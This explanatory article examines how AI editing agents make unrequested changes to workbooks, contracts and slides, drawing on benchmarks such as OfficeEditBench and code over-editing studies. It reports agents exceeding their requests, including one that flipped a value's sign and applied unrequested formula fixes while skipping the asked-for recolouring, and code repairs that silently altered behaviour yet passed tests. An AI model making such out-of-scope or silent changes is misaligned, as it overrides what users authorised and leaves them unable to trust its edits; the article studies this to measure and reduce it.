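# Unrequested changes to figures and text in documents edited by AI agents

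## What counts as an unrequested change

A document-editing agent is a language model with tools for opening a workbook, contract, report or slide deck, changing it and saving the result. The user describes the change in ordinary words. According to Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?*, Copilot has an editing mode that changes the workbook directly from such a description. Anthropic's similar assistant, Claude in Excel, highlights each cell it updates and adds explanatory comments. Many requests concern only one figure, clause or heading. Sometimes the saved file also contains unrequested changes, which are differences in places that the user never mentioned and that the request gave no reason to touch.

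Agents reach the contents of a file in several ways. The most familiar is to click and type in the application as a person would. Another is to use a programming interface, a set of commands that an application accepts from other software. In a slide-making task in *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026), one agent working on screen took about forty steps to type a background colour into a properties window, style the text through menus, fetch a video through a file dialog and type in its position. Another agent, which could run code inside the office program LibreOffice, put in the content and saved the slide in three calls. Excel has more than one programming interface. *Back to the Future* (2026) describes VBA, Excel's own macro language, which reaches every feature but runs only on Windows, and OfficeJS, a newer JavaScript interface that works across platforms.

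An agent can also edit a file by running code on it, without opening the application. OpenPyXL, a Python library, reads and writes Excel workbooks this way, but it does not support macros or some kinds of Excel object. Such code relies on *Office Open XML*, the format of .xlsx, .docx and .pptx files. Each file is a ZIP archive of XML parts, which are text files with tags that label their contents. *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that unzip a Word document, rewrite the XML and zip it again.

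A model can edit a document by writing the whole document out again with the change included. This is called *regeneration*, and it requires the model to copy every unchanged sentence correctly. In a *patch edit*, the model sends only the changed pieces, and the rest of the file stays as it was. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) tested both methods on scientific manuscripts.

### One workbook, one request

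Suppose a company keeps its sales plan in a workbook with three sheets. The Actuals sheet holds last year's twelve monthly sales figures, totaling 1,200,000. Cell B7 of the Assumptions sheet (Assumptions!B7) holds the expected growth rate, 4.0%. Cell B4 of the Forecast sheet multiplies the sum of the actuals by one plus the growth rate and shows 1,248,000. In A1 of the same sheet, somebody has typed the note "Assumes growth of 4.0%". The user asks the agent to change the growth rate in Assumptions!B7 to 4.5%.

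The *target* is the cell, clause, paragraph or object that the request names, here B7. A *required consequence* is a change elsewhere that the request makes necessary. The two in this workbook are the forecast, which must rise to 1,254,000, and the note, which must read 4.5%. Excel will update the forecast when it recalculates, but no formula updates the note. *Protected content* is everything that the edit should leave unchanged, including the twelve actuals, the other assumptions, the column widths and the formula in Forecast!B4. That formula is easy to overlook because the result in the same cell must change.

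The *scope* of a request is the set of changes it authorises, which includes the change to the target and any other changes that this requires. An *unrequested change* is any change to protected content, even if it looks like an improvement. Researchers who measure the problem make much the same distinction. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) lists what must change and what must stay the same for each task, and Kruthof labels every sentence of a manuscript as a direct target, a required update or protected.

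An agent can change less than the task requires or more, which Wu and Wu call under-editing and over-editing. An agent that changes B7 but leaves the note at 4.0% has under-edited, and the workbook now contradicts itself. An agent that makes every required change but also "tidies" the actuals by rounding them to the nearest thousand has over-edited. One output can contain both failures, and avoiding one does not help avoid the other. For example, an agent that returned the workbook untouched would not over-edit, but it would make none of the required changes. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of agents that maintain software documentation, uses "over-editing" differently, to mean editing when no change is needed at all.

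A test has to cover both the target and everything else. A *preservation check* tests whether protected content is unchanged, and is scored separately from the target. A *strict pass* requires a result to pass every check, on both the target and protected content. These checks often start from a *diff*, a list of the differences between two versions of a file.

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) reports two scores for workbook tasks, and an unrequested change can affect them very differently. The first is the share of cells needing a change that ended up with the right value, and it ignores side effects. The second gives credit only if every cell in the output matches the reference workbook. If the agent handles the growth rate, the forecast and the note correctly but also overwrites a tax rate in Assumptions!B9 that the forecast doesn't use, it gets full marks on the first score and zero on the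 second.

### Kinds of unrequested change

**Altered numbers** are the most obvious kind of unrequested change, but they can be hard to notice when the user already expects a figure to change. If the agent rounds March from 108,450 to 108,000, the forecast comes out at about 1,253,530 instead of 1,254,000. *SpreadsheetBench 2* reports a real and more blatant case. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was asked only to fix font colours in a 13-sheet valuation model of the software company Atlassian, where blue type marks typed-in inputs and black marks formulas. Cell C90 needed blue type, but the agent changed its value from −0.3 to 0.3 instead. It applied 13 fixes, most of them unrequested corrections to formulas and logic, and skipped the requested recolouring.

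**Deleted rows** can leave equally little trace. If July and August both read 107,900, an agent might remove one as a duplicate. The spreadsheet program would adjust the sum to cover eleven months without showing an error. *Kale* (2026), which presents a prototype spreadsheet system, identifies these automatic adjustments to formulas when a table's structure changes as a source of bugs. Agents can also delete columns by mistake. *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to delete every column with a certain word in its header. Its code deleted each match as it went along, which shifted the remaining columns to the left and caused the code to skip columns or delete the wrong ones.

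**Reworded or shortened clauses** are often right next to the text the user asked to change. In one of Wu and Wu's document tasks, the agent edited the right passage and gave the correct deadline, 30 days after acceptance, but dropped the condition requiring a compliant invoice. Protected content can begin in the middle of the sentence that the user asked to change.

**Changed formatting** in Word files typically comes from replacing a whole paragraph's text to edit part of it. Word stores a paragraph as runs, which are stretches of text with the same formatting. The agent instructions in *HybridCUA* (2026) warn against assigning new text to a whole paragraph through the Python library python-docx, because this drops the runs' formatting. If an agent corrected one word this way, a bold defined term nearby would lose its bold.

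**Changed file state** covers settings other than text, numbers, and appearance on the page. Wu and Wu found workbooks in which a hidden worksheet called Lists was visible after Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, edited a few cells. They add that this alone doesn't make a workbook unusable. It might matter a good deal if the hidden sheet held salaries and the workbook then went to a client.

These kinds of change overlap, since deleting a row also changes a total. They are mainly useful for working out which changes a given check could have caught. For example, comparing cell values would catch the rounded March figure but miss the hidden sheet that became visible.

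### Borderline cases

By the definition used here, a corrected typo is an unrequested change, though a mild one. Suppose the second row of Actuals is labelled "Febuary" and the agent corrects the spelling while changing the growth rate. The correction is right and the user would probably have agreed to it, so putting it in the same category as a changed sales figure can seem pedantic. But the user now has an extra difference to read and approve, and a formula in another workbook may be looking up the misspelled label. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) notes that when a program needs only a small repair, extra rewriting that might be reasonable elsewhere takes code reviewers longer to read and check. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, says that in tasks such as translating or reformatting text, the model should leave alone whatever nobody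 asked it to change, though in a conversation it may mention that other changes are warranted. A count that treats a corrected typo as equal to a lost contract condition needs some measure of severity beside it.

The answer would differ for a looser request. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent document, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want the model to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". They give the example of a user who asks for help with the flow of an essay and probably doesn't want substantive edits to its content. That request would easily cover correcting a typo, but not changing a claim. Some requests are ambiguous. One of Wu and Wu's tasks asked the agent to list cancelled flights separately, and the agent added a row for them to a review sheet. The automatic checker marked the row as a change outside the target, but Wu and Wu leave open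 whether the request had authorised it.

A recalculated total is easier to classify. When the user names only B7 and Forecast!B4 goes from 1,248,000 to 1,254,000 as a result, the new total is a required consequence and does not count as an unrequested change. The formula exists so that the forecast follows the assumption, and the job would be unfinished if the total stayed at 1,248,000. Flagging the change may still be useful, as somebody may already have quoted the old figure to the board.

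This holds only while the formula stays in place. If an agent types 1,254,000 into B4 instead, the number is correct now but will be wrong when the rate next changes. Wu and Wu report that a person operating an agent found it had replaced an AVERAGE formula with a constant, and the workbook failed the test of whether its results still responded to the source data. That is an unrequested change even though the number displayed is correct. An automatic recalculation is not always a required consequence, either. When a deleted row shrinks a sum to eleven months, the recalculation is automatic, but it is further damage from the deletion.

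Internal identifiers are harder to judge. Word gives each paragraph style an ID that readers never see. Suppose an edit changes a heading style's ID from 12 to 7 and updates every heading that uses it. The document looks the same. Counting this as an unrequested change would put a storage detail in the same category as a missing condition, and it would raise the failure rate of any agent whose software renumbers IDs on saving. The argument for counting it is that other parts of a file refer to these IDs, and those references are not always updated. Ding and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which an XML library renames the short prefixes on tags while other parts of the file still use the old ones. Word may then reject the file or silently discard the edits.

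A changed style identifier should probably count as an unrequested change only if it breaks a reference, such as when a template or macro can no longer find the style. If everything that used the old identifier still finds the same style, protected content is unchanged. The evidence needed to check this is often missing. The operator of WorkBuddy, another agent in Wu and Wu's study, blamed renumbered style IDs for five failed Word edits. The stored results show that something outside the target failed its check in all five, but they don't record the IDs, so Wu and Wu leave the cause open.

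The hardest case is an error that the agent notices and fixes without telling the user. For example, June's figure might be 10,800 while every other month is near 108,000. Somebody probably dropped a digit, which would make the forecast wrong at any growth rate. An agent that changes June to 108,000 gives the user the better forecast they presumably want. But the forecast is now 1,355,574, about 8% above what the request would have produced, and the user will attribute the whole rise to the growth rate. The Actuals sheet may no longer match the company's accounts. The original June figure may even have been correct, if the shop was closed for most of the month. The agent that flipped the sign of C90 also believed it was correcting an error in the data.

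So the silent fix counts as an unrequested change, and it is arguably worse than the typo because the user has no reason to look for it. Askell and colleagues say that a model fixing one bug should point out others it notices, but not necessarily fix them. OpenAI is stricter: the model must keep to the scope it has agreed on with the user, even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest, and should give notice and ask for approval if a wider scope would help. (These rules are from the October 2025 text. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and the summary of the revision in its *Model Release Notes* mentions no change to them.) A fix that the agent reports afterwards is still unrequested, but the user can at least undo it.

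An agent can report a suspected error only if someone will read the report. In an example from OpenAI's document, a developer asks the model to add type labels to a short piece of code that contains a likely bug, and to return only the code. The document says the model should leave the bug in and not mention it, since another program may be reading the output. Under the same rule, an agent editing the workbook would leave June's 10,800 unchanged along with the other eleven figures, and the user would get a forecast based on the June figure without any warning.

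## How a narrow edit reaches the rest of a file

When an agent changes the growth rate in Assumptions!B7, the way it writes the new value to the file affects which other parts of the file are at risk. The same is true of text documents. Suppose a supply contract is about 5,000 tokens long (tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes). Clause 7.2, which is about 50 tokens long, gives the buyer 30 days to pay. The user asks the agent to change this to 45 days and doesn't mention the other clauses.

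An agent could change clause 7.2 of a contract by writing out the whole contract again, sending only the new clause, running a script that loads and saves the file, or editing the XML inside it. Any of these methods can get the clause right and still change something else in the contract.

### Copying everything else

To regenerate the contract, the model has to produce all 5,000 tokens again, although only one number should change. Suppose it has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of miscopying each token (an invented rate). The chance that n tokens are all correct is then (1 − 0.00001)^n, which is about 95.1% for the full 5,000 tokens and about 99.95% for a 50-token patch to clause 7.2. Regeneration would therefore damage about 49 in every 1,000 such contracts, and the patch about one in every 2,000. Any error in the patch would also fall inside clause 7.2, which the user will probably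 read anyway.

An agent that writes a script to rebuild the sales plan workbook from scratch has to retype the twelve sales figures and the formula in Forecast!B4. It can reproduce only what it has seen. If it read the workbook as a plain table of values, the new file will lack the original's column widths, comments and hidden sheets, however accurately the model copies.

Patch edits can also change text they shouldn't. The model typically sends a piece of old text with its replacement, and a program searches the file for the old text. If the model sends only "30 days" and the program replaces every match, the notice period in the termination clause changes as well. Quoting more of the intended clause avoids this, and a misquotation usually makes the search fail visibly. But an agent with tools for small edits may not use them. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel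 and Neville (2026) found that models in a basic tool set-up still mostly wrote out files and did no better than models without tools.

Real copying errors are not independent, so the 95.1% is only an illustration. Before writing each token, a model scores every candidate. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between the scores of the correct token and its strongest rival while Qwen3-8B, a small open model, copied passages from its input. Most correct tokens led by a wide margin, and errors clustered where the lead was close to zero. In one random key, the model wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" but copied every character around it correctly. In another case, it stopped after the first sentence of a laboratory procedure, apparently because the full stop looked like the end of the passage.

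A contract without such doubtful spots might therefore survive regeneration far more often than 95.1% of the time, and one with several far less often. Trying again may not help much. When Zhang and colleagues ran their contract task with three random seeds, Qwen3-8B answered exactly 16.3%, 16.3% and 17.0% of the time. These similar totals suggest, but don't prove, that mostly the same passages failed each time.

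Miscopied words are probably not the main reason Qwen3-8B scored 16%. The model had to find the requested clauses in a company's filing and return them in a structured format, and a clause that began or ended in the wrong place counted as a failure. Further training on the task raised its score to 96.5%, so it could evidently copy legal text well once it had learned where to start and stop.

Repetition makes copying harder, even for much larger models. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy long strings of two symbols and to turn lists of 200 to 500 measurements into Python lists. All three failed on a substantial share of these inputs, and their accuracy on longer ones often fell well below 50%. The researchers also repeated a short block to make a string of 1,000 symbols, then flipped some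 symbols at random. The models copied less accurately as more of the repetition remained.

Their explanation is that models copy partly by context. The model finds a place in the source where the last few tokens it wrote also occur, then writes what comes next there. If the text repeats, there are several such places. Wen and colleagues found attention patterns that fit this account in a small model they had trained, but for the commercial models it is a conjecture. In the Actuals sheet, July and August both read 107,900. After writing July's figure, a model copying only the column of figures could continue from August's and skip to September. Twelve rows with month names beside them are unlikely to cause this, but a ledger with thousands of similar lines might.

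Wen and colleagues deliberately chose strings that are hard to copy, and ordinary prose seems much easier. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports perfect copying of passages from research papers that were new at the time. Errors appeared in randomised filler text, where meaning gives no clue to what comes next. A model regenerating the supply contract would therefore probably copy most clauses accurately, and a schedule of near-identical part numbers and prices would be the first place to check.

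*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) suggests that models capable of much harder tasks still miscopy because training minimises the average error per token. One wrong token in 5,000 hardly changes that average, even if it turns a 30-day notice period into 80 days. The paper also suggests that training models to be helpful and concise may lead them to summarise or restructure long, repetitive passages. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown how much of the damage to documents it explains.

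### What a file library drops

A script avoids most of this copying. With openpyxl, an agent can load the workbook, set B7 to 0.045 and save, and none of the sales figures pass through the model. The library copies them instead, by reading the file's XML parts into objects in memory and writing new XML from those objects when it saves. Anything the library has no object for is missing from the new file.

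openpyxl's *Tutorial* warns that the library does not read everything in an Excel file, and that shapes disappear when a program opens and saves an existing workbook under the same name. Kubo, in *The shapes in the loaded workbook are all removed after save*, demonstrated the loss with two commands, one to load a workbook and one to save it. Kubo made no edit at all, and every shape was gone. No language model took part, so the cause of this loss is certain. In the sales plan, it would remove an arrow or text box that somebody had drawn beside the forecast.

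Other losses depend on the options used to load the file. By default, openpyxl discards macros and any formatting that applies to only part of a cell's text, such as one red word or a subscript. The agent has to turn on an option to keep either. Saving overwrites an existing file without warning, so the original may be gone before anyone notices. Copying a sheet within the workbook is a poor backup, because openpyxl's copy leaves out images and charts.

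An option called data_only can do worse damage. It makes the library load each formula's last stored result in place of the formula. Suppose the agent uses it to read the current forecast, then sets Assumptions!B7 to 4.5% and saves the same workbook. B7 is now correct, so a check of that cell alone would pass the file. But Forecast!B4 now contains the fixed number 1,248,000, which is the forecast for the old rate, and it will no longer update.

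Helfer, in *Too much information lost when saving workbook*, updated a complex report through openpyxl and lost chart colours, axis labels, shapes inside charts and coloured words inside cells, and all the formulas were replaced by values. Steinhagen, in *Extended Reading Capability of Excel Files*, wrote data into a workbook whose headings used subscripts and superscripts for engineering parameters, and the save turned these into ordinary text. Newer releases have probably fixed some of these problems. An older openpyxl manual page, *Simple usage*, listed images and charts as lost on saving, while the present tutorial lists only shapes. The damage from a save therefore depends on the version installed on the agent's machine.

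The Word library python-docx, by contrast, keeps XML that it has no special support for and writes it back, so loading and saving a file without edits is much less destructive. But if an agent assigns new text to the whole paragraph in clause 7.2, the paragraph loses formatting and its live cross-reference becomes plain text. The reference still reads "clause 12.1", but it no longer updates when the numbering changes.

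### Broken references inside the file

An agent can bypass these libraries by editing the XML directly, which leaves shapes, charts and anything else it doesn't edit unchanged. But Word may split "30 days" across several runs, so that a search for the whole phrase finds nothing. The agent may then rewrite the paragraph's XML, which brings back the copying problem on a smaller scale.

The greater danger is that the parts of the package depend on one another. For example, a worksheet with an embedded PDF holds only a short identifier, which an entry in a separate relationships file connects to the PDF. If that entry is missing, the PDF is unreachable even though nobody deleted it. In openpyxl's user group, Carpenter describes a workbook with embedded objects whose relationship entries were apparently lost when it was saved (WP141 and Carpenter, 2024). An agent that rebuilds a package by hand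 can make the same mistake. Ding and colleagues warn about renamed tag prefixes, which break references in a similar way.

Editing one piece of text in an Excel file can also change other cells, because Excel usually stores each distinct piece of text once, in a shared list, and the cells hold only positions in that list. Suppose the note "Assumes growth of 4.0%" appears in Forecast!A1 and also in Assumptions!D7, where it records last year's plan. Both cells point to the same entry. An agent that edits the entry to read 4.5% correctly updates the forecast note but makes the record of last year's plan wrong. If the agent deletes an entry, every later entry moves up one position, and labels throughout the workbook change.

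### Styles, lists and rows that serve many places

Shared structure causes unintended changes however the agent edits the file, even in Word or Excel itself. Most paragraphs in a contract take their appearance from a named style. If the user wants clause 7.2 in italics, the agent can format that paragraph directly or change the style it uses. Changing the style also italicizes every other clause that uses it.

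Checking the clause alone does not show which of these two edits the agent made. In WordInferBench, Ding and colleagues read the formatting that Word applies to the target, so italics set directly and italics inherited from a style get the same score. That is fair to the agent, since the user sees the same clause either way, but it means that only the separate check of the rest of the document can detect the changed style.

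Numbered lists spread changes in a less visible way. Suppose the agent adds the new payment period as clause 7.3 and leaves 7.2 as it was. The old 7.3 becomes 7.4, and so on down the list. Word can update cross-references inserted as live fields, but if clause 12 contains the typed words "subject to clause 7.3", it now refers to the payment period, and its legal meaning has changed even though nobody edited it.

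Inserting a row in a workbook has a similar effect, and the result depends heavily on how the agent edits the file. Suppose the agent adds a row above row 7 of Assumptions to record the source of the new rate, which moves the growth rate from B7 to B8. If the agent inserts the row through Excel, Excel updates the formula in Forecast!B4 to point to B8. openpyxl moves the cells but does not adjust the formulas that refer to them, so Forecast!B4 still points to B7, which is now empty. Excel treats the empty cell as zero growth, and the forecast falls to 1,200,000. Any macro that reads the rate from B7 by address would fail either way.

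Sorting can separate values from their labels. If an agent sorts the twelve sales figures by size but leaves the month names in place, the total is still 1,200,000 and the forecast is still right, but nearly every month has the wrong figure. Named ranges let formulas use a name such as GrowthRate in place of a cell address, so an agent that points the name to a different cell affects every formula that uses it.

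These mechanisms follow from how the file formats and programs work, so there is little doubt that they can cause unrequested changes. It is much less clear how much of the damage in real files they cause, because benchmarks that compare saved files mostly record what changed rather than why.

### Rewriting more than the request needs

None of this explains why an agent that was supposed to fix font colours in the Atlassian valuation model corrected formulas instead. In that case, the AI model itself wrote the extra changes. Researchers have studied this behaviour most closely in code, where they can plant a small bug in a working program and know in advance how small a repair it needs.

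*When Models Edit Too Much* uses 400 Python functions of about ten lines each, with one or two planted bugs, such as "less than" changed to "less than or equal to". Half of the functions can be repaired by changing one token. The main measure, excess edit distance, is the number of token changes between the buggy function and the model's repair, divided by the length of the longer version, minus the same figure for the smallest known repair. A score of zero means the model changed no more than it had to, and 0.2 means it changed roughly an extra fifth of the function. Only repairs that pass the function's tests count.

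Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the average excess was 0.195. The models differed widely:

| Model, at high reasoning effort | Functions repaired | Excess edit distance | Excess when told to preserve the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.075 | 0.059 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 0.159 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.438 | 0.228 |

Of these three models, Opus 4.7 fixed the most functions and changed the least, so successful repairs evidently don't require large rewrites. In one example that needed a single changed line, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. The added lines checked the input, converted data types and handled missing values, and the result passed the same five tests as the one-line fix.

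Edit distance can be high for a valid alternative repair as well as for over-editing, so it somewhat overstates the problem. An annotator reviewed 100 high-scoring repairs and judged 79 to contain unnecessary changes, 17 to be valid alternatives and 4 to be unclear. Among 530 of the most heavily rewritten repairs, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks and 63% solved the task again in a different way. The most worrying are the 35% that changed the function's outputs or side effects, because these repairs had passed every test.

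*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) finds the same habit with a different measure, the share of a model's changed lines that a correct repair needed. The measure allows two spare lines per bug. The main test has 5,751 programs with one to four single-line bugs. The prompt told all nine models to edit minimally, but none scored above 72%. GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76% of the programs, but only 40% of the lines it changed were necessary. These figures are lower than a random sample would give, because the benchmark leaves out 1,838 programs that at least seven of the nine models had repaired perfectly. On a separate set with longer bugs, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 78%, and GPT-5.5 scored 61%.

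A few of the extra edits were improvements. The benchmark's creators inspected by hand a set of passing repairs that contained unnecessary changes. In 1.9% of them, the model had fixed real bugs that were also present in the reference solution, which is like correcting June's sales figure without telling anyone. In 67%, the model had altered code that was already correct.

Asking a model to preserve the original code reduces over-editing. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, the ordinary prompt ended with "Fix and complete my function", and a second version added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". This reduced the average excess by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131. The excess fell in all 50 settings, and the share of functions repaired rose slightly, from 81.5% to 83.7%. Since nothing else in the prompt had changed, this is good evidence that the wording of a request causes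 part of the over-editing, though much of it remained after the added instruction.

More specific instructions worked better on Qwen3-14B, the only model tested with several versions of the prompt. Its excess was 0.123 with the ordinary prompt, 0.074 with the preservation clause, 0.035 when the prompt asked for the smallest possible patch and 0.024 with a limit of three changed lines. The limit suited this test unusually well because no repair needed more than two lines. A user who asks for a new growth rate often doesn't know how many cells have to change with it, and too tight a limit could stop the agent from updating the note in Forecast!A1.

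*Precise Debugging Benchmark* shows that such instructions can make a large difference. When the prompt let models debug freely, the share of their edits that were necessary fell for every model tested. It fell by 40 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to below 20% for GPT-5.1-Codex. Giving models up to three attempts, with test results after each one, made them more likely to pass but generally no more precise. The results only showed whether the program worked, so models had no reason to undo unnecessary changes.

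Training can reduce excess edits more durably. *When Models Edit Too Much* describes an experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in which reinforcement learning rewarded repairs that passed the tests and subtracted points for excess edits. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored lower than a failed one. On kinds of bugs not in the training, the trained model repaired 78.2% of programs, with an excess of 0.050. When the same training rewarded only correctness, the model repaired 73.5%, with an excess of 0.189. On real bugs in Java programs, the model trained to limit edits changed 35 tokens on average, down from 52 before training, and its success rate stayed about the same (7.0%, compared with 7.4% before).

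After being trained to imitate minimal repairs, the model repaired 93.2% of programs with familiar kinds of bugs but only 45.8% of those with new kinds. Its score on a general coding test also fell from 32.6% to 17.7%. With reinforcement learning, it scored 33.2% on the same test.

The difference between the two rewards fits a common-sense explanation of over-editing: if training only checks whether the result works, a model isn't penalized for changing more than it needs to. But an experiment on one small model cannot show how the commercial models came to over-edit. The numbers also don't apply to workbooks and contracts. Tests catch some harmful rewrites of code, but a contract with a reworded warranty opens and prints normally. The Atlassian case shows that models over-edit documents too. A clear instruction would probably reduce this as well, but the code experiments don't establish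 by how much.

### Finding the cause of a particular change

Suppose the edited contract comes back with "thirty (30) days" shortened to "30 days" in the termination clause. The model may have miscopied the phrase or tidied it, and the saved file looks the same either way. Two tests can help narrow down the cause. Loading and saving the original without an edit, as Kubo did, reveals losses caused by the library. Asking the model to reproduce the original unchanged reveals copying errors, though a model that tends to tidy text may do so here too.

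The agent's command log often shows the cause more directly. If its script writes 108,000 into June's cell, the model made that change and the library only saved it. If no command touches the cell, the change came from the software or from something the cell shares with the target. Wu and Wu found the hidden Lists sheet visible after an edit. If the log had no command to unhide it, the software that saved the workbook would be the likely cause.

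## OfficeEditBench: single requests on workbooks, slides and documents

OfficeEditBench tests whether agents can carry out one request on office files and leave everything else alone. Wu and Wu collected results from three commercial agents on the same 170 tasks, 510 outcomes in all, and froze them on September 26, 2026. The agents were Codex, run under the label gpt-6-sol; Doubao, an assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance; and WorkBuddy, Tencent's agent for office work. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) is a separate test of agents.

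| Tier | Tasks | Files in each task | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | One workbook, slide deck or document | Change a date, a formula, a slide's text or a heading |
| Medium | 70 | One file or a linked pair | Make a business correction that also affects charts, notes or conclusions |
| Hard | 50 | A workbook, a deck and a document, plus two or three files of evidence | Apply the approved changes across all three |

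Among the Hard files, workbooks have 160,000 to 220,000 rows, decks have 112 to 142 slides, and documents have 86 to 104 pages.

Wu and Wu wrote the requests themselves. They built the files partly from public data, such as company filings and city contracts, and invented the approvals and personnel in the Hard tasks. The pass rates therefore measure performance on these tasks, not on a sample of requests from users. The 50 Hard tasks share four sets of source files, so they are less varied than 50 tasks with separate files would be.

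### A correction that has to reach two files

In task OBM-032, a business analyst asks an agent to correct California's electricity total for January 2024 in a review workbook and to update the slides for a meeting. The workbook shows 20,705,477 megawatt-hours, but the source records show 20,075,477. Two digits are swapped, which makes the total 630,000 megawatt-hours too high.

The new total has to appear in the workbook, in a chart on the slides and in the conclusions that rely on it. The chart is a native PowerPoint chart, which stores its numbers in a small embedded workbook and a cached copy, and both have to change. The chart must also stay editable, so a picture of a corrected chart would not be enough. The protected content includes the raw sales records and the data for the other states and months.

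Wu and Wu use the task to illustrate two hypothetical failures. An agent could correct only the workbook, leaving the analyst with slides that contradict it at the meeting. Or it could update everything but also rewrite the raw sales records, changing the evidence for the correction. WorkBuddy, Doubao and Codex all passed every check on this task, so current agents can make a correction in two files without disturbing anything else the checks cover.

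### The task contract

Wu and Wu write each task as T = (W₀, R, E, A, V). W₀ is the set of starting files, R is the request and E is the evidence that the agent can see. A specifies which changes the request authorises, and V is the checking program. If W₁ stands for the files that the agent returns, the edit has to meet two conditions:

- t(W₁) = 1 for every target check t
- q(W₁) ≡ q(W₀) for every protected observation q

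The first condition covers the target and its required consequences. Each check returns 1 if, for example, the chart contains the approved total.

The second is the preservation condition, which requires each protected observation to be the same in the returned file as in the starting file. A protected observation is something the program reads from a file, such as the text of a paragraph, the formula in a cell or whether a sheet is hidden. The sign ≡ stands for whatever comparison the task uses, so the two files don't have to be identical byte for byte. Wu and Wu take the starting values from the files they gave the agent, because otherwise changes they had made while preparing a task could count against the agent.

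In the sales plan workbook, the formula in Forecast!B4 would be one protected observation, so typing a constant over it would violate the preservation condition. The condition protects only what is on the list of observations. If none of them covers the comments on the Assumptions sheet, an agent could delete all the comments and still pass.

Eight of the Hard tasks also require the agent to ask, before editing, about something the request leaves open. The operator then gives a fixed reply.

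### Strict passes and partial scores

Wu and Wu express the strict pass as a product of check results, each 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure, so one failure makes the product 0.

OfficeEditBench also reports partial scores out of 100. On an Easy task, the output gets 10 points if the file can be read, 10 if its structure is intact, 70 for the target and 10 for leaving content outside the target unchanged. On the other two tiers, the program calculates a target score S and a preservation score P. The combined score on most Hard tasks is C = 0.8S + 0.2P. If the agent has to ask a question first, the weights are 0.7 for the target, 0.2 for preservation and 0.1 for the interaction.

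These weights penalize damage only lightly. A Hard output with a perfect target would score 80 even if it failed every preservation check. An agent that returned the files unchanged would score 20 on most of the tasks.

Wu and Wu tested the checking program on files they had prepared. It accepted all 50 reference solutions to the Easy tasks and rejected all 50 unchanged inputs. It also rejected all 50 files in which the requested edits were correct but one unrelated change had been made, although these files had an average score of 90 out of 100. In one of them, both requested updates were correct, but the unrelated change overwrote cell A1 on a sheet called Purchases.

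An agent that damaged something in every file could therefore average 90, the same as an agent that returned nine perfect files out of ten and failed to deliver the tenth. Most users would much prefer the second agent, because they would know which file to redo.

The test shows that the program detects the kinds of changes its makers planted. It is weaker evidence that the program's verdicts on real outputs are fair, because the reference files and the checks may rest on the same assumptions.

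The following table gives each product's strict passes, with its mean partial score in brackets.

| Tier | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 43 of 50 (91.6) | 29 of 50 (63.6) | 42 of 50 (98.4) |
| Medium | 37 of 70 (82.4) | 35 of 70 (78.4) | 44 of 70 (89.0) |
| Hard | 0 of 50 (45.9) | 0 of 50 (43.5) | 0 of 50 (51.3) |

The partial scores are not comparable between tiers, because the checks and weights differ.

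### Easy: right targets in altered files

Codex met the target in all 50 Easy tasks but got only 42 strict passes. The eight failures were all workbooks that scored 90, and in each one the hidden sheet called Lists had become visible. When Wu and Wu compared the files before and after editing, the sheet order, frozen panes, merged cells, tables, hidden rows and columns, and the number of charts and images all matched.

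Codex's eight faults are identical, so they probably have one cause. If they do, fixing it would raise Codex's score to 50 out of 50. The 16% failure rate is an accurate measure of the share of faulty files a user would have received, but it isn't evidence of eight separate errors.

On the 20 Easy workbooks, WorkBuddy and Codex had the same mean score of 96 but different patterns of failure. WorkBuddy passed 19 workbooks and lost 80 points on the other. Codex passed 12 and lost 10 points on each of the remaining eight.

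WorkBuddy's one failed workbook also shows how coarse the Easy scores are. The operator said it contained the requested values, but it scored 20 because two target cells failed their format checks and the first row of the Purchases sheet failed its preservation check. Every Easy output scored 100, 90, 20, 10 or 0, so in practice a file got all 70 target points or none.

Five of WorkBuddy's seven Easy failures were Word documents, and the operator blamed those five on renumbered style IDs. If the renumbering was harmless and the only fault in all five, WorkBuddy would have 48 passes instead of 43. That is the most generous reading, because three of the five also failed a check on the target itself.

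Doubao's total of 29 passes is even harder to interpret. It passed 19 of 20 workbooks and 9 of 10 documents, but only 1 of 20 presentations. The other 19 presentations scored 10, the points given for a readable file. When a presentation fails the structural check, the program can't match its objects to those in the original, so it marks the target and preservation checks as failed too. The scores therefore don't show whether Doubao made the requested changes correctly in those 19 presentations. Their structure did change, and the cause may well be the same each time.

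The operators followed different rules about retries, so a difference of one pass between WorkBuddy and Codex doesn't show that either is better. WorkBuddy needed three attempts to deliver one Easy file and two to deliver another, and its operator repeated four more tasks after network or interface problems. Five of those six tasks ended in a pass, so WorkBuddy could have had as few as 38 passes if only first attempts counted. Doubao's Easy results use the first delivery for each task, but its Hard results come from a corrected final set after reruns. How the operator chose Codex's Easy and Hard results isn't documented.

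Wu and Wu also can't rule out that the agents had access to the reference answers, which are public. Access would have raised the scores, so it can't explain the failures.

### Medium: a new deadline and a lost condition

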